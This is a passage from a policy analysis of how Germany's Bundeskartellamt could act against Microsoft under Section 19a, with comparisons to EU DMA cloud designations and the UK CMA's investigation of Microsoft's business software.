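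Mundt sounded less hopeful when he presented the report. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *AI as an accelerant for market concentration*, he called AI "an accelerant of the first order" for market concentration and predicted that entirely closed ecosystems would replace today's gatekeepers. For Microsoft, that prediction goes well beyond the evidence in the designation announcement, in which his own authority described the company's system as generally open. Copilot's modest sales also do not suggest that customers are already locked into Microsoft's AI.

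The campaign group Foxglove and 13 other organisations want the Bundeskartellamt to open a sector inquiry, an investigation of a whole industry, into cloud and AI. Foxglove's *Germany competition regulator says its "crucial to identify potential abuses"* presents this as a first step towards preventing US companies from taking over Germany's AI sector. Since November 2023, the Bundeskartellamt has been able, under certain conditions, to require particular companies to notify deals below the usual thresholds after a sector inquiry. An inquiry might therefore allow it to review some future AI acquisitions while they can still be stopped.

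## From the finding to a prohibition: possible cases and reactions

A year and a half after its designation, Microsoft still appeared to be the only one of the five designated companies without a follow-up proceeding. In its April 2026 evaluation, the Bundesregierung counted seven such proceedings. Four began under Section 19a(2), and the other three were older abuse cases that the Bundeskartellamt later extended to the new provision.

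Three of the seven cases, all against Alphabet, are closed. A fourth, about Meta's virtual-reality headsets, is essentially over. The government names two of the three cases still running, one about Amazon's control of sellers' prices and one about Apple's rules on tracking users across apps. The third is very probably the other of the authority's two older Amazon cases under Section 19a.

None of the four finished cases required a prohibition. Alphabet made or promised changes in all three of its cases, and Meta changed its product after the authority objected. A Microsoft case could therefore easily end in a negotiated settlement.

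### What Microsoft's critics want stopped

Microsoft responded to the designation by promising to cooperate with the authority, which cost it little. Its critics mostly object to particular practices.

Nextcloud, a German company that makes open-source software for storing and sharing files, complained in 2021 that Microsoft bundled its storage service, OneDrive, with Windows. Competitors have to persuade Windows users to install something else. The complaint could fit the first group of practices in Section 19a(2), which includes exclusive pre-installation, and it involves Windows, the one product that the authority calls dominant. But the DMA already applies to Windows, so a German case might add little.

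ITPro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices* mentions two other complaints. Slack complained to the EU in 2020 about the bundling of Teams. In 2022 CISPE, a trade group of European cloud providers, alleged that Microsoft charged customers more if they ran its software on a rival's cloud. CISPE later settled with Microsoft, and other industry groups criticised the deal.

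The licensing complaint has the most detailed evidence. Kirkwood and colleagues trace the problem to 2019, when Microsoft created a category called "Listed Providers", made up of Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Microsoft itself. It then limited customers' ability to move licences they already owned to these providers' clouds. Amazon and Google now mainly obtain the software through a separate licensing programme, which does not offer them Windows 10, Windows 11 or Microsoft 365. Customers that move their Windows Server licences to Azure, however, get a discount.

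The CMA concluded in 2025 that these practices partially foreclosed rival cloud providers, meaning that Microsoft raised their costs and limited their access to software that customers need, without shutting them out completely. Kirkwood and colleagues also cite the CMA's finding that the wholesale prices Microsoft charged AWS and Google for Windows Server and its database software, SQL Server, were higher than the prices it charged its own customers. A rival in that position would lose money on the software if it matched Microsoft's price.

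The academics see a "clear intent" to raise these competitors' costs. Intent is harder to prove than a price difference, but the Bundeskartellamt could probably build a case on the prices alone. The third group in Section 19a(2) would fit such a case because it covers hindering competitors on a market where a designated company can expand quickly. But the CMA examined competition in the UK, so the Bundeskartellamt would have to gather its own evidence about customers and prices in Germany.

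The CMA recommended that its own board prioritise an investigation under the UK's new digital markets law, rather than ordering Microsoft to change its terms. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised this indirect remedy when the CMA first proposed it, and Kirkwood and colleagues complain that the harm continues in the meantime. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns against Microsoft's terms, told the CMA that the delay matters because companies are still moving from their own servers to the cloud. Those that complete the move under the present terms may never have had a free choice of provider. The coalition has an obvious interest in quick intervention, but its argument is sound and applies equally to Germany.

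### A worked example: Copilot in Microsoft 365

According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, from January 2025 Microsoft gave existing Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscribers access to Copilot and other new features at no extra charge until their subscription period ended. It then moved them by default to a more expensive plan that included those features.

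The CMA is investigating under consumer law whether Microsoft misled subscribers about the new features and the price increases. A competition authority would be more concerned about the effect on other suppliers of AI assistants. A subscriber who already pays for Copilot has less reason to pay for a rival, even if Microsoft explained the changes clearly.

If Microsoft did the same with its business subscriptions and the Bundeskartellamt opened a case, the third group would again be the natural choice. The law's examples of such hindrance include making one product conditional on another and linking a product to the automatic use of another that is not necessary for it, without giving users enough choice.

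Of the examples, automatic use fits Copilot more closely, though Microsoft could reply that a Copilot button in Word does not force anyone to use the assistant. The authority would not have to prove automatic use, because the examples are not exhaustive. It would have to show that Microsoft can quickly expand its position in AI assistants and that the bundle hinders competitors.

For the first point, the authority could rely on its account of Teams and on the number of companies that already have Microsoft 365. Proving hindrance would take more work. The authority could ask large customers whether they cancelled or rejected another assistant after receiving Copilot, and whether they did so because of price, quality or convenience. It could also ask rival developers whether their assistants can access a customer's documents and calendars as easily as Copilot can.

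Present evidence would make this difficult, since few customers pay for Copilot. Kirkwood and colleagues also cite reports that Microsoft has scaled back some Copilot integrations after users complained. They favour intervention against Microsoft in general, but say the danger from Copilot has not yet materialised and should be monitored. They are concerned about the future because an assistant becomes more valuable and harder to replace as it learns how an organisation works.

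A case against Microsoft's current Copilot add-on for businesses would be weak, because customers decide separately whether to buy it. The case would be much stronger if Microsoft included Copilot in every business subscription and raised the price for everyone.

Microsoft would then have several possible justifications, which it would have to prove:

- It could describe Copilot as an improvement to Office, comparable to a spell checker, and argue that customers expect new features in a subscription.
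- It could point to security, because an assistant that reads confidential files has to respect the customer's rules about who may see them.
- It could argue that customers remain free to switch Copilot off or buy another assistant.

Security might justify strict conditions on rival assistants' access to company files, but it would not justify making customers pay for Copilot if they do not want it. The comparison with a spell checker is also imperfect, because companies buy AI assistants as separate products from many suppliers.

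### How commitments could end the case

A company under investigation can offer to change its behaviour. If the authority is satisfied, it makes the commitments binding and closes the case, which saves both sides a long dispute over whether the original practice was lawful.

The closest precedent concerns Google Automotive Services. Alphabet offered carmakers Google Maps, the Google Play app store and Google Assistant for their vehicles' built-in screens only as a bundle, so those that wanted the popular map service had to take all three. In April 2025 Alphabet committed to licensing each service individually, so carmakers can now combine them with competitors' products. The German government believes that the Bundeskartellamt acted just before the market tipped irreversibly towards one supplier. This is hard to verify because nobody can observe what would have happened without the commitments.

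Meta had planned a different kind of link, requiring every buyer of its Quest 2 headset to have a Facebook account. After the Bundeskartellamt intervened, Meta allowed people in Germany and other countries to use the headset with a separate Meta account.

Following the Google model, Microsoft could offer its business subscriptions with and without Copilot. The price difference would be crucial, because customers have little reason to choose the version without Copilot if it costs almost the same. Kirkwood and colleagues also want Microsoft to give rivals access to the necessary programming interfaces on transparent and non-discriminatory terms, with advance notice of important changes. For Copilot, this access would matter at least as much as separate pricing, because a rival assistant that cannot read a customer's files would be a poor substitute even if the customer saved money by leaving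 Copilot out.

They recommend the European Commission's settlement over Teams as another model for dealing with bundling and default settings. Microsoft agreed to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price. The Commission reached the settlement under ordinary EU competition law, so regulators could also tackle a Copilot bundle without Section 19a. But Slack had complained about Teams in 2020, and Teams was long established by the time the Commission accepted the commitments in 2025.

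### A narrow window before the designation lapses

The Bundesregierung puts the average length of the completed follow-up proceedings at two years and two months. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would run as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Bundeskartellamt opens the case |
| March 2029 | It issues its decision |
| Late 2029 | Microsoft's designation lapses |
| December 2030 to February 2031 | The Bundesgerichtshof rules on an appeal |

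The last row assumes that an appeal would take 21 to 23 months, as Amazon's and Apple's appeals against their designations did. This estimate is rough because no court had reviewed a decision under Section 19a(2) by the time of the government's report.

The average may also understate how long a contested case would take, because it comes from completed proceedings in which Alphabet agreed to make changes. The Amazon pricing case came under Section 19a in November 2022, and the government still listed it as ongoing in April 2026, almost three and a half years later. Even at the average pace, the authority would have to start by about the summer of 2027 to reach a decision before the designation lapses.

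It is uncertain whether a prohibition would remain in force after the designation ends. The authority can prohibit conduct only by a designated company, so Microsoft could argue that the order would then lose its legal basis. The authority could answer that Microsoft only has to be designated on the day of the decision. If Microsoft were right, an order issued in March 2029 would bind it for little more than half a year, and the designation would end before the court ruled.

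A new designation would largely avoid the problem. The authority would have to establish Microsoft's position again, which took 18 months the first time, so it would need to begin by early 2028 to avoid a gap. The second examination might be quicker, since it could build on the first. Alphabet did not appeal its designation of December 2021, so that designation should lapse much earlier than Microsoft's, around the beginning of 2027, unless the authority renews it.

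### The EU's plan to make Azure a gatekeeper service

Cases elsewhere could make a German one less necessary. On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Microsoft and Amazon of its preliminary view that Azure and AWS should fall under the DMA. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes them as an important gateway between businesses and their customers, although neither meets the law's quantitative thresholds.

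Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* reports that gatekeeper designation would subject Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services to obligations and bans. InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's coverage, explains that the companies would have to make their clouds work with other companies' programs, let customers move their data to another provider, and stop favouring their own related products.

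Both companies object. Amazon's cloud business warns that the rules will reduce investment and innovation in Europe. Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google's cloud business and Gemini AI, and says this omission harms fair competition. The Commission answers that Azure and AWS are far ahead of their competitors in turnover, capacity and investment. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, added that their importance would only grow.

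The Commission explained why it started with these two companies, but it did not fully answer Microsoft's objection. If Azure and AWS have to make it easier for customers to leave, Google can win those customers without having the same duties. This may be an acceptable result of regulating the largest providers first, though the Commission would have to look at Google again if its share grew considerably. Amazon's warning is harder to assess, because compliance costs money but smaller providers may invest more if they expect customers to be able to switch.

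The missed thresholds are a weaker objection than they may seem, because the Commission can rely on a qualitative assessment instead. The thresholds are also based partly on user numbers, which are a better measure for a social network than for a cloud platform whose direct customers are mostly businesses.

The Commission's final decision is late. In early October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had a draft and planned to adopt it the following month. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designation was coming, but the Commission had still not confirmed it. If the Commission decides before the end of the year, Microsoft will have until about mid-2027 to comply.

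A German case about leaving Azure would then add little. Another EU law, the Data Act, will also ban charges for switching cloud providers from 12 January 2027. The licensing complaint, however, concerns the price of Windows Server and other software on clouds that compete with Azure. An Azure designation would probably not cover those prices, and it would not cover the sale of Copilot with Microsoft 365 either.

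### The UK case comes closest to the German one

The CMA is pursuing both of those issues. On 14 May 2026 it began investigating whether Microsoft has strategic market status, a designation that lets it impose specific rules of conduct on a company. On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft for its "business software ecosystem", according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The proposal is not yet final, and the legal deadline is 13 February 2027, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026).

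The investigation covers office software, operating systems for PCs and servers, databases and security software. According to Kirkwood and colleagues, the CMA has suggested that it could require fair and non-discriminatory software prices whichever cloud a customer uses, allow customers to take existing licences to the cloud of their choice, and give them a real choice between bundled and separate products. Alongside its proposal, the CMA published an "indicative roadmap" of areas in which it may intervene (CMA, *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*).

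ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), from a US technology think tank, argues that the CMA's case is too broad because "business software" covers everything from Windows to Copilot, whereas the CMA's earlier designations for search and mobile platforms were closer to individual products. The objection would apply even more strongly to the German designation, which also includes Xbox and LinkedIn.

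Kirkwood and colleagues support the UK investigation but share part of this concern. They warn that a single designation could lead the CMA to overlook differences in competition between markets such as databases and office software when it chooses remedies. They cite the German decision as a useful comparison because it covers the whole company but lets the Bundeskartellamt target one practice at a time. This is also a good answer to ITIF, because in both countries Microsoft faces a new rule only after the authority makes a further decision about specific conduct, and it can contest the rule's breadth then.

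UK rules would not bind Microsoft in Germany. Microsoft might prefer to use the same terms across Europe, as Meta did when it changed its headset policy beyond Germany, but its recent conduct in cloud services suggests otherwise. In March 2026 the CMA announced that Microsoft and Amazon were taking steps on interoperability and on the fees for moving data out of their clouds, which it described as changes for UK customers. By October the CMA thought the companies could do more, and in November it began asking cloud developers for further evidence.

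The Bundeskartellamt therefore has some reason to wait for the CMA's decision in February 2027. It could learn from the evidence and see whether Microsoft offers German customers the same terms. If it waited until the UK rules were in force and had been shown to work, it would probably miss the summer of 2027, the latest that a case of average length could start and still finish under the present designation.
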